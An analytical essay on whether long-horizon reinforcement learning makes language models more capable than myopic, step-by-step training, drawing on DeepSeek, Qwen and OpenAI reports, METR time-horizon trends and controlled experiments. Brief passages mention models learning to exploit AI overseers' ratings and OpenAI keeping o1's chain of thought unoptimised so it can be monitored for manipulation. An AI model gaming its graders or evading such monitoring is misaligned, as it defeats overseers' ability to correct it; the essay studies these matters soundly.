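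Guo and colleagues then tested whether a smaller model could reach similar results through its own reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba base model with 32 billion parameters, for more than 10,000 updates on mathematics, programming and science problems, and it reached 47.0% on the AIME. The same base model reached 72.6% when they instead fine-tuned it on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned version also did better on graduate-level science questions (62.1% against 55.0%) and programming problems (57.2% against 40.2%).

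This kind of copying is very myopic because the student learns to predict its teacher's next token, and nothing later in the answer changes the credit for that token. A developer with a strong enough teacher could apparently skip long-horizon training for the student without lowering its scores on these tests. But the teacher got its skill from outcome reward. Outcomes probably shaped the examples too, because DeepSeek's pipeline used rejection sampling, which typically keeps only attempts that end in a correct answer. The experiment therefore shows that myopic training can pass this ability on, but not whether it could have produced the ability in the first place.

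The smaller model may also have failed to catch up more because of its size than because of the training horizon. In DeepSeek's early attempts, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on the AIME, because they repeated themselves as their answers got longer. The researchers concluded that the method needs a capable base model, which fits the exploration argument above.

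### From longer turns to more turns

OpenAI next trained agents to work over multiple turns. Its deep research agent, released in February 2025, searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report. OpenAI said it had trained the agent end to end, meaning that reinforcement learning covered both the searching and the writing. A grader model compared the results with known answers or a list of criteria. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning on real programming tasks to train Codex, a coding agent it released that May. Codex typically takes 1 to 30 minutes to complete such a task.

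Between these two, OpenAI (2025) announced o3 and reported that it had increased both reinforcement learning compute and test-time reasoning by another factor of ten and still saw clear gains. It also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to use tools. According to the o3 system card, the model browses the web and runs Python during its chain of thought. Each tool result starts a new turn, so o3 combined the two kinds of lengthening, although most of its answers took less than a minute. OpenAI again did not disclose the reward or the credit scheme.

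By 2026 some training episodes lasted hours. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba trains its models to build a complete software repository from a written description. The model works through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which runs its commands, hands parts of the job to sub-agents and summarises the history when it gets too long. The average attempt by a model with 122 billion parameters took 1.93 hours. When the flagship Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, made 16 attempts at a task, the longest took four hours or more in 61% of cases. An attempt can involve hundreds of exchanges and close to a million tokens.

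When the attempt ends, another model scores the code using independently written tests, and an attempt that runs out of time can still earn partial credit. The algorithm compares this one score with the scores of 15 other attempts at the same task and applies the result to as many as five strands of the attempt, which can include the work of sub-agents and the summaries. A choice that a sub-agent makes in the first ten minutes can thus earn credit from a test that runs four hours later. After 48 updates, Qwen 3.8's score on NL2RepoBench, a test of repository building, had risen from 52.5% to 58.5%.

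One of Alibaba's experiments comes close to withholding the final score from part of an episode. The researchers trained the 122-billion-parameter model on only one strand per attempt, taken from the main agent. Over 42 updates, training scores were lower than with five strands, and the updates were less stable. Scores with five strands matched those with every strand. This suggests that the final score provides useful feedback on the omitted parts of an attempt. But the one-strand version gave those parts no feedback at all, so the experiment doesn't show how well good step-by-step scores would have worked for them.

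Rohin Shah defended approval-based training in the 2020 debate and now leads alignment and safety work at Google DeepMind. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, he said that developers would not run reinforcement learning over year-long attempts, and that attempts might last "a week or a month at most". Wiblin, the interviewer, changed this to "a week at most" for the present in his summary of the episode. Shah was speaking for himself and guessing about the future, so his remark isn't evidence that any company already trains on week-long episodes.

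| System | Training task | Length of an episode | Reward | What gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | Reasoning problems | One long turn | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Mathematics, code, science, logic | One turn of up to 65,536 tokens | Correct answer and format | Every token of the answer |
| Deep research (2025) | Web research | Many turns, 5 to 30 minutes in use | Match with known answers or criteria | Searching and writing, details undisclosed |
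| o3 (2025) | Reasoning with tools | Several turns, usually under a minute in use | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Golubev and colleagues' agent (2025) | Bug fixes | Dozens of turns | Tests pass, minus a deduction for length | Every token of the attempt |
| Qwen 3.8 (2026) | Building a repository | Hundreds of exchanges, often over four hours | Score for the final code | Up to five strands of the attempt |

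### What long episodes cost

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was at first cheap compared with pretraining. Guo and colleagues put all of DeepSeek-R1's training at 147,000 hours on H800 chips, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. That is about 5% of the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3. The share then grew. In July 2025, xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning at pretraining scale. That December, DeepSeek put the post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 at more than 10% of its pretraining cost. These figures include single-turn reasoning and, in DeepSeek's case, other kinds of post-training, so they overstate what developers spend on long-horizon training.

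Developers also pay for training environments, which combine a task, a simulated workplace and an automatic way to score the result. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in their R1 report that environments for tool use were not hard to build. But in September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Anthropic may not have spent that much, and an environment built for whole-task training could also be used for step-by-step training.

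Long attempts also leave expensive chips idle. In the simplest arrangement, all the chips run attempts and then all of them train, so a few slow attempts delay everything. Because each attempt's credit depends on the scores of its whole group, one slow attempt can also delay training on 15 finished ones. The usual alternative permanently assigns some chips to running attempts and the rest to training, but the training chips then wait hours between batches. Alibaba's system moves chips from one job to the other as attempts finish. It completed the 48 updates of Qwen 3.8 in 75 hours, compared with 91 for the simplest arrangement and 135 for the fixed split.

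Developers can keep the chips busier by starting new attempts before the last update is ready. The model that learns from an attempt is then a newer version than the one that began it, and the attempt may reinforce choices that the newer version would no longer make. Wang and colleagues measure this staleness in updates:

average staleness = φ + (μ − 1)/2,

where φ is the number of extra batches of attempts in the queue and μ is the number of updates between one release of new weights and the next. With half an extra batch and three updates per release, the model is on average 1.5 updates ahead of the version that started the attempt. A longer queue means less idle time and more staleness.

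The computing time per attempt also rises steeply. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on about 5.3 million answers in 198 hours on 512 chips, or a little over a minute of chip time per answer. Qwen 3.8 was trained on about 24,600 attempts in 75 hours on 192 machines. If each machine held the usual eight chips, each attempt took 4.7 chip-hours, about 250 times as much. Part of the difference comes from Qwen 3.8's greater size.

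Slower updates slow down research. R1-Zero's updates took about 70 seconds each, while Qwen 3.8's took more than an hour and a half. At the slower rate, a researcher may wait days to find out whether a new idea helps. DeepSeek said it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because evaluation was slow, and R1 was not much better than DeepSeek-V3 at such work.

### The revealed-preference argument

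Economists infer what people value from what they pay for, and call this revealed preference. The same reasoning applied to developers would go roughly like this:

1. Training on long episodes with a distant reward costs much more than myopic training.
2. Developers knew what the cheaper option could achieve.
3. They chose long episodes, and kept choosing them, because they wanted more capable models.
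4. So they judged that the longer training horizon adds enough capability to justify its cost.

The claim about cost is less secure than the previous paragraphs suggest, because some of the expense comes from the length of the task and would remain under myopic training. A myopic coding agent still has to work for three hours before it can practise the fourth, unless the developer saves unfinished projects and starts it from those. But myopic training could avoid the wait for a final score by training on each turn as soon as an overseer had rated it.

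But at 300 turns per attempt, Alibaba's run would have needed more than 7 million ratings, whereas outcome reward needed fewer than 25,000 scores. AI overseers could supply the ratings, but DeepSeek's experience suggests that a model in training learns to exploit them. Ngo made a similar point about AlphaGo. Outcome reward may therefore cost less overall, even with the idle chips, and companies might prefer it for that reason even without believing that the longer horizon makes models more capable.

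Developers may also have known little about the alternative. They had private results. OpenAI saw o1 improve as it added reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek tried its method on a model of about 30 billion parameters before scaling up. But those results compare more reinforcement learning with less. None of the developers' reports described here contains a matched myopic run at frontier scale, which would be needed to measure the cost of myopic training. DeepSeek's trials of process rewards come closest, but they concerned steps within a single answer, and process rewards need not be myopic.

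Cost alone doesn't explain the lack of published comparisons with myopic training. Alibaba trained its flagship model three times for all 48 updates, once with each way of scheduling the chips, and the training scores matched. Another run with a shorter training horizon would probably have cost about as much as one of these, plus the cost of scoring each step. Companies may have done this privately, but it seems at least as likely that few of them saw myopic training as a serious option, since standard software credits the final score to every step by default.

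### Other reasons to train on long tasks

Companies might also have chosen long episodes because their rivals did. In a survey drawing on more than 500 works, Zhang and colleagues link researchers' growing interest in agentic training to the releases of o1, DeepSeek-R1 and o3. Copying a successful competitor is sensible when a company's own evidence is weak, but it makes the number of companies using long episodes a poor measure of how much evidence supports them.

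Suppose two training methods initially seem equally likely to be better, and each company's private trials favour the better one 70% of the time. If ten companies independently get results that favour long-horizon training, the odds that it is better are (0.7/0.3)^10, or nearly 4,800 to 1. If only two get such results and the other eight copy them, the odds are (0.7/0.3)^2, or about 5.4 to 1. A third company whose own trials favoured the other method should still put the odds at about 2.3 to 1 in favour of long-horizon training. It would therefore be right to ignore its own result and follow the first two, in what economists call an information cascade.

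A model can also learn to imitate other models through its training data. Guo and colleagues found that the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have started with some reasoning skill learned from those answers. To check, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1. It scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, versus 7.9% for the standard version, so at least part of the gain didn't depend on copied reasoning.

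Customer demand is another reason. A company that sells coding agents has to make them reliable with real tools over long sessions. Wang and colleagues train through Claude Code partly because a simplified substitute would prepare the model for conditions different from those in actual use. That is a good reason to train on long tasks, but it doesn't explain why credit has to be assigned all the way back to the earliest steps, since a myopic method could use the same tool and tasks.

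Benchmarks give companies another reason to train on long tasks. Companies advertise their scores on software engineering tests, and Alibaba built training tasks for each of the three benchmarks it reported. OpenAI found that people strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. A company may spend a lot to gain a few points on a closely watched test, even if the gain is narrow. A program can also check most of the tasks with long episodes, which is a separate rival explanation for why developers chose them.

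OpenAI also had a safety reason, unrelated to capability, to avoid one kind of step-by-step feedback, the approval or disapproval of individual thoughts. It wanted to monitor o1's chain of thought for signs of manipulation, and it believed this would work only if the model could express its thoughts freely. So it avoided training the chain of thought to comply with its policies or to please users.

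### Conviction or fashion

Even so, fashion can't easily explain why companies kept going. Once a company has copied a method, it sees its own results, and a disappointing method that takes up thousands of chips is expensive to keep. OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1, after seeing o1's results. Wang and colleagues cite at least four other systems from 2026 that move chips between running attempts and training, so several groups expected to keep using long episodes. These choices are good evidence that the training improves models compared with stopping earlier, but weaker evidence that myopic training on the same tasks would have done worse.

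DeepSeek's choices look particularly independent. Many observers believed that o1 had learned from step-by-step examples, so a company that only wanted to follow OpenAI would probably have scored individual steps too. DeepSeek tried process rewards, judged that the benefit didn't justify the extra computation, and relied on final answers instead. It also tried and abandoned the kind of tree search that had worked for AlphaGo. It limited its training on software engineering while evaluation was slow, although coding agents were already attracting a lot of interest.

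Better evidence would come from how companies respond when circumstances change. Companies that believe in long horizons because of their own results would likely lengthen episodes most where distant consequences matter and leave them short elsewhere. They would likely lengthen them further when the cost of idle chips falls, and shorten them when a private comparison favors shorter ones. They would also likely pay for long-horizon training in models that only their own staff use, even though it wouldn't impress customers. Companies that were following fashion would adopt the method soon after a rival announced it, across many kinds of task, and drop it when the rival did.

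The most informative evidence would come from a well-funded company switching to step-by-step approval while keeping everything else competitive. If it stayed level with its rivals on long tasks, the revealed-preference argument would lose most of its force. If it fell behind and switched back, the argument would become much stronger, although one company's failure could still be due to poor overseers.

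### A gain of unknown size

Suppose that long-horizon training really is the more expensive option and that companies chose it for capability. A company will choose it when

V × G > C,

where G is the expected gain in points on some measure of capability, V is what a point is worth to the company and C is the extra cost. The choice therefore tells us only that G is greater than C/V. If C is positive, so is the expected gain, but it could be tiny when a point is worth a great deal.

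Alibaba's decision to run long-horizon training is weak evidence of how much the longer horizon helped, because the company would have made the same choice whether it contributed one of the six points gained or all of them. At DeepSeek's price of $2 per chip-hour, and again assuming eight chips per machine, the 75 hours of training cost about $232,000, or $38,000 per point. (The real figure must be higher, since newer chips cost more and this leaves out staff, failed runs and the work of building tasks.) Even if myopic training had delivered five of the six points for free, the long-horizon run would still have been the right decision as long as the last point was worth more than $232,000, which is not much for a company competing to sell its flagship model.

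The gain is also only expected. A company might reasonably fund a method that it thinks has a one-in-five chance of a large improvement, and rivals with similar hopes could all turn out to be wrong. And if outcome reward is cheaper than step-by-step ratings, C is negative, so the inequality can hold even when G is zero or slightly negative.

The training that companies decline to do is also informative. In early 2025 DeepSeek didn't think large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering was worth the wait, and in 2026 Shah expected developers to stop lengthening episodes at a week or a month. A company stops when the next extension isn't worth it, so its stopping point depends on the gain from one more hour or day. That gain could be small for a company already training on four-hour tasks, even if the first move from one turn to many had improved its models enormously.

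## Trends in the length of tasks that models complete

If long-horizon training adds a lot of capability, models should have started improving faster at long tasks after developers adopted it. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this progress. It is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a human. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not the training horizon.

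### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Inferring from examples how to convert data between two formats takes a person about an hour, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. A program scores every attempt.

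METR timed skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR then has each model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to its results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × ln(h / t),

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

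OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks of 25 minutes, according to a forum post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Tasks therefore had to be about 5.5 times shorter for its success rate to rise from 50% to 80%. By the same curve, its success rate fell to 20% on tasks of about 12.5 hours. These rates are averages over very uneven results. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

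A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately. The calculation doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model.

Still, long tasks tend to require many dependent steps. In its summary of the research, also called *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR observed that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

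Those are skills that long-horizon training ought to teach, but a model could also acquire them in other ways. Suppose a task fails at the first error, and the model gets each step right with probability q. The number of steps it can complete half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln q,

which is 69 steps at q = 99% and 138 at q = 99.5%. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task, however the model learned to make fewer errors. Accurate feedback on single steps could produce the same increase. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to correct itself in episodes of only one turn, so even recovery from mistakes doesn't require training over many turns.

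### Growth since 2019

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They suspected that growth had sped up in 2024, but they had only a few models to judge by.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and the leading models were becoming able to complete them. The update raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR now estimated that the time horizon doubled about every four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about every three months for those from 2025 alone. In November 2026 METR extended the tasks again and found a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. Over two years, that rate multiplies the time horizon by 100, compared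 with 11 at the original doubling time of about seven months.

| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
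| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

If a working week is 40 hours, the time horizon grew 48-fold in 20 months, or one doubling every 3.6 months, although METR changed the tasks twice during that period.

The individual estimates are much less certain than the smooth trend suggests. Ajeya Cotra, who made the 2020 forecast described earlier and now works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The suite had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

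The trend seems more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. Such errors could move every model's time horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but no variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%. ErnestScribbler did not test for one possible bias. If METR recruited stronger professionals for the harder tasks, their times would understate how hard those tasks were, and the true growth would be faster than measured.

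### The November 2026 study

The latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of how well public models do work that could speed up AI research. METR added tasks far longer than the earlier ones, which makes it harder to measure how long humans take. If three professionals each spent 100 hours on one task, METR would have to pay for 300 hours of work to get one data point. Most of the human times in the new suite are therefore estimates, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

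The team also added open-ended tasks that require judgment and have no quick check of success. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs on whether they could use them and found none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR placed newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar".

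These results suggest that a long training horizon is of limited use without a trustworthy final score. A researcher may need months to find out whether an evaluation was worth building, and a philosophical argument may never be settled, so in both cases there is little outcome to reward. But myopic training would need an overseer who could recognise a promising design or a sound argument immediately, and the philosophy result suggests that AI overseers aren't yet as good at this as people.

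The study had only a few judgment tasks, and two coarse grades a year apart aren't enough to show a trend. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often writes about the limits of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

### Whether reinforcement learning caused the speed-up

Time horizons grew faster after developers scaled up reinforcement learning around 2024, but this is a before-and-after comparison, without a second group of developers who kept to the old methods.

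The timing does fit the shift in training. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted the performance of later models. On three measures, including METR's time horizon, the best predictions came from separate straight lines for models that reason at length before answering and models that don't. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

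The fourth measure, the benchmark WeirdML, is close to a control group. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI found no speed-up there, and suggests that developers hadn't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at tasks of that kind. If a general improvement in models had caused the acceleration elsewhere, progress on WeirdML should have sped up somewhat too. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so a moderate speed-up could have gone undetected.

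Even on the other three measures, the break isn't certain, because several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as two straight lines. The reasoning models also introduced several changes at once, including heavier reinforcement learning and more test-time compute, which Ord credits with much of the gain. All three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and developers have concentrated their training.

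Attributing the speed-up to a longer training horizon is harder still. One of the three measures that sped up consists of mathematics problems, which a model can generally answer in a single turn. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, also sped up, so the acceleration extends well beyond long tasks. Training that is myopic between turns would also keep whatever one-turn reinforcement learning, the kind used to train R1-Zero, contributed to the speed-up.

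If training over many turns made a large separate difference, growth in task length should have sped up a second time in 2025, when developers widely adopted such training. METR's shorter doubling time for 2025 models is weak evidence that it did, because it is based on few models and on estimates with the wide intervals described above.

METR's units also complicate the comparison. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth up to 2024 may therefore have been unusually easy. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed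 30 minutes by early 2025, so this can't explain the rapid growth since then and, if anything, makes it more impressive.

In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, examined the effect of reinforcement learning. Greenblatt had thought that a massive scale-up might bring the 50% time horizon to eight hours by then, but GPT-5 reached a little over two. By his count, the doubling time had fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He thought progress had become somewhat faster, but that large scale-ups in reinforcement learning had not produced very large jumps and that a single bump when o3 came out could have accounted for the change. He lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

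Task lengths then grew faster than he predicted. He expected them to double about every 170 days, which would have taken them from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to about 15 hours by November 2026, compared with METR's figure of a working week. His observation about the earlier scale-ups still holds, because the later growth could have come from better training tasks, larger models or faster research as well as from more reinforcement learning.

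In another essay, *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Redwood Research, 2025), Greenblatt argues that long-running trends stay straight because developers keep finding new improvements. Better reinforcement learning tasks may have been one of those improvements, so a before-and-after comparison could miss their effect if progress would have slowed without them.

The gap between the old trend and the new one could therefore understate what reinforcement learning contributed. Suppose time horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years. If they would otherwise have doubled every 7 months, the final time horizon was about 11 times as long as it would have been. If progress from pretraining was fading and they would otherwise have doubled only every 14 months, it was about 35 times as long. We can't determine from METR's data which comparison is right. Neither figure measures the cost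 of myopic training, since both include the effects of everything else that changed along with the training horizon.

### The slowdown that forecasters expected

In early 2026 one forecaster on an online forum predicted that growth would return to the seven-month trend during 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of training compute. A company that uses 5% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold by shifting compute from other uses, but only once. After that, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the company's total compute, which has historically grown three- or fourfold a year.

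The November figures show no return to the older trend. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is nearly the same as the 3.5 months that the forecaster started from, but METR also fits its trend to models from before 2026, which weakens this evidence. The last two rows of the table alone suggest a doubling about every five months, but the figure for Opus 4.6 is too uncertain for this comparison to mean much. The forecast also extended to 2027.

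A slowdown when predicted would have been good evidence that the scale-up of reinforcement learning had driven the faster growth. No slowdown has appeared so far, which is harder to interpret. Developers may have had more room to scale up than the forecaster thought, or they may have learned to use the same compute better. Something else may also have become the main source of growth.

### AI-assisted research at Anthropic

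AI-assisted research is a strong candidate for explaining the recent acceleration in capabilities. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data about the company's training runs, compute and unreleased models, and on interviews with staff. It found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the confidence interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The main public measure was an internal version of Epoch AI's index.

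METR thinks several causes may have started the acceleration, but that AI doing AI research is probably most of the reason it has continued. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be making research labour at Anthropic about ten times as productive to have this effect, because progress also depends on compute for experiments and training. Staff members' informal estimates averaged about 12 times.

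Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI automation. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest model family, with no lasting change in pace. METR's data on internal models count against a jump alone. The forum user dprkay found in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that these data fit a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. If the jump came from a larger model, it would be a gain from scale, which a developer using myopic training could also get.

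If METR is right, some of the growth in 2026 came from improvements that AI systems helped discover, and longer training episodes may not have contributed directly to that part. But if the agents that helped were useful because of long-horizon reinforcement learning, a developer who adopted myopic training would have weaker research assistants and might fall further behind with each generation of models. The cost of myopic training, defined with all else held equal, would not include that loss.

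### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and scores that a program can compute. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite. Google also released data on real internal work in its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon.

The writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these figures with the benchmark trend. As Faisal reports, Naam put the 80% time horizon on real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. He took METR-style estimates for the same models from extrapolations based on Epoch AI's index. Those estimates were 33 times as long for OpenAI, or about nine hours, and 41 times as long for Google, or about six hours. Naam also found that the 80% time horizon at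 OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

One of the three objections that Naam's essay responds to is that Epoch AI's index may be a poor basis for the comparison. This objection has some merit, because the ratios of 33 and 41 compare a measurement on real work with an extrapolation, not with a direct test of the same models on METR's tasks. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. That might matter for forecasts about the whole industry, but it can't explain why each company's own models do so much worse on real work than on benchmarks.

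The remaining objection is that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Suppose 15% of them were, perhaps because the instructions were wrong or an essential file was missing. To succeed at 80% of all the tasks, a model would need to succeed at 94% of the possible ones, or odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If success fell with task length as it did for GPT-5, this alone would make the 80% time horizon 5.5 times shorter.

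The choice of people to time could matter just as much. METR mostly times contractors who are new to a project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI and Google measured tasks by the time their own employees would need, the same work would count as much shorter. Together with a moderate share of impossible tasks, this could account for the entire gap.

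Neither explanation readily accounts for a widening gap, because a constant difference in measurement would not change the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found in early 2025 that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace. Naam's comparison suggests this may no longer be true, although four months is a short time to measure a trend. If models are improving more slowly on real work, the tenfold annual growth partly reflects how closely METR's tasks resemble the ones developers train on, and it exaggerates how much a myopic developer would lose on other work.

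## Experiments that vary the training horizon

Developers changed other things along with the training horizon from one generation of models to the next, so comparing generations can't isolate the horizon's effect. Controlled experiments isolate it better, because one team trains several copies of the same model and chooses what differs between them.

These experiments bear on two claims that people often conflate. One is that models need practice on long tasks so that they encounter situations that arise late in a task, such as a cluttered workspace or the results of their own earlier mistakes. The other is that long tasks require long-horizon credit, so that a reward at the end can reinforce a choice made near the start. Myopic training rules out only long-horizon credit, so a model trained this way can still practice on long tasks.

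Suppose a team trains three copies of one model. Copy A trains on short tasks. Copy B trains on long tasks, with a separate score for each step. Copy C trains on the same long tasks with the same scores, but later scores also count towards earlier steps. If S is a copy's success rate on new long tasks, then

S(C) − S(A) = [S(B) − S(A)] + [S(C) − S(B)].

The difference between B and A is the value of practice, and the difference between C and B is the cost of myopia. Many experiments train only something like A and something like C, so they measure only the sum of these two differences.

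### Longer tasks with the same rules

In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied the length of tasks while keeping the difficulty of each step the same. In Sudoku, for example, each extra empty cell requires another action, but the rules don't change. The team, from Microsoft Research Asia and Yonsei University, also used Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a traffic jam, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. According to the research index labindex, they mainly trained Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and checked their findings on a 4-billion-parameter model and on closed models such as GPT-5-mini.

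Increasing the number of actions a task required was enough on its own to make training severely unstable, and learning could collapse altogether. Kim and colleagues attribute this to problems with exploration and credit assignment, both of which get worse as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model fills each cell correctly 80% of the time and one wrong digit ruins the puzzle. It then solves 33% of puzzles with 5 empty cells, 11% of those with 10 and 3.5% of those with 15. Suppose also that the algorithm compares attempts within groups, as DeepSeek's did with groups of 16. With groups of eight, about 96% of groups contain at least one success on the shortest puzzles, but only 25% do on the longest. A group in which every attempt fails provides no training signal, because every score equals the average. In the remaining groups, the update makes every digit in a failed attempt less likely, even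 though about 79% of those digits are correct on puzzles with 15 empty cells.

Two fixes each made training more stable and improved results on the three kinds of task. One let the model use larger actions that bundle several steps together, and the other broke the overall goal into subgoals.

Bundling several cells into one action doesn't by itself raise the success rate. If the model gets each cell right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it fills three cells correctly in 51% of its actions but still solves only 3.5% of the 15-cell puzzles. The gain must come from something else, perhaps from reasoning about related cells together or from dividing credit among five actions instead of fifteen. Bundling also doesn't make the training myopic, since the final score still covers every cell. It moves the work of several turns into one, which would make each turn harder for an overseer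 to rate.

Subgoals can shorten the training horizon in the full sense if the reward for reaching each one goes only to the steps that led up to it. This is safe in Sudoku because a proper puzzle has only one solution, so a correct row will still be correct at the end.

Kim and colleagues also found that models trained with shorter horizons did better on longer versions of the task without further training, which they call horizon generalization. This would follow from the argument in the forum reply to Cotra's forecast, at least for puzzles in which late moves require the same reasoning as early ones. But according to labindex, artificially lengthening the horizon again during training eventually led to collapse.

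The training algorithm may cause some of the trouble. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) used Kim and colleagues' measure of step accuracy for Sudoku puzzles that need at least 5, 10 or 15 actions. On the 15-action puzzles, a model trained with GRPO, the group-comparison algorithm DeepSeek had used, took more and more unnecessary turns as training went on. A model trained with the paper's own method stayed close to the minimum number of turns. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the GRPO model had more randomness in its choices during training than during testing, while the other model used the same setting for both.

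The Microsoft study measures a drawback of long horizons, which is nearly the reverse of the drawback of myopia. Task length and the span of credit assignment increased together, so we can't tell how a model would have done on long puzzles with a separate score for each cell. A simple program could supply those scores perfectly for Sudoku, and a myopic model would probably have avoided the collapse, but few real jobs have such a program.

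### Episodes that lengthen during training

Long episodes might still be worth using if there were a safer way to reach them. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) starts with short episodes and lengthens them in stages. In its search environment, an agent answers questions by looking things up over several turns and receives one score between 0 and 1 at the end. The paper compares three limits on the number of turns during training: fixed at 5, fixed at 10, and rising as training proceeds.

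With a limit of 10, the agent explored more deeply, but training was unstable and often collapsed, with the agent repeating itself and making redundant searches. With a limit of 5, training was stable, but results soon stopped improving. The rising limit gave the highest reward in the long run.

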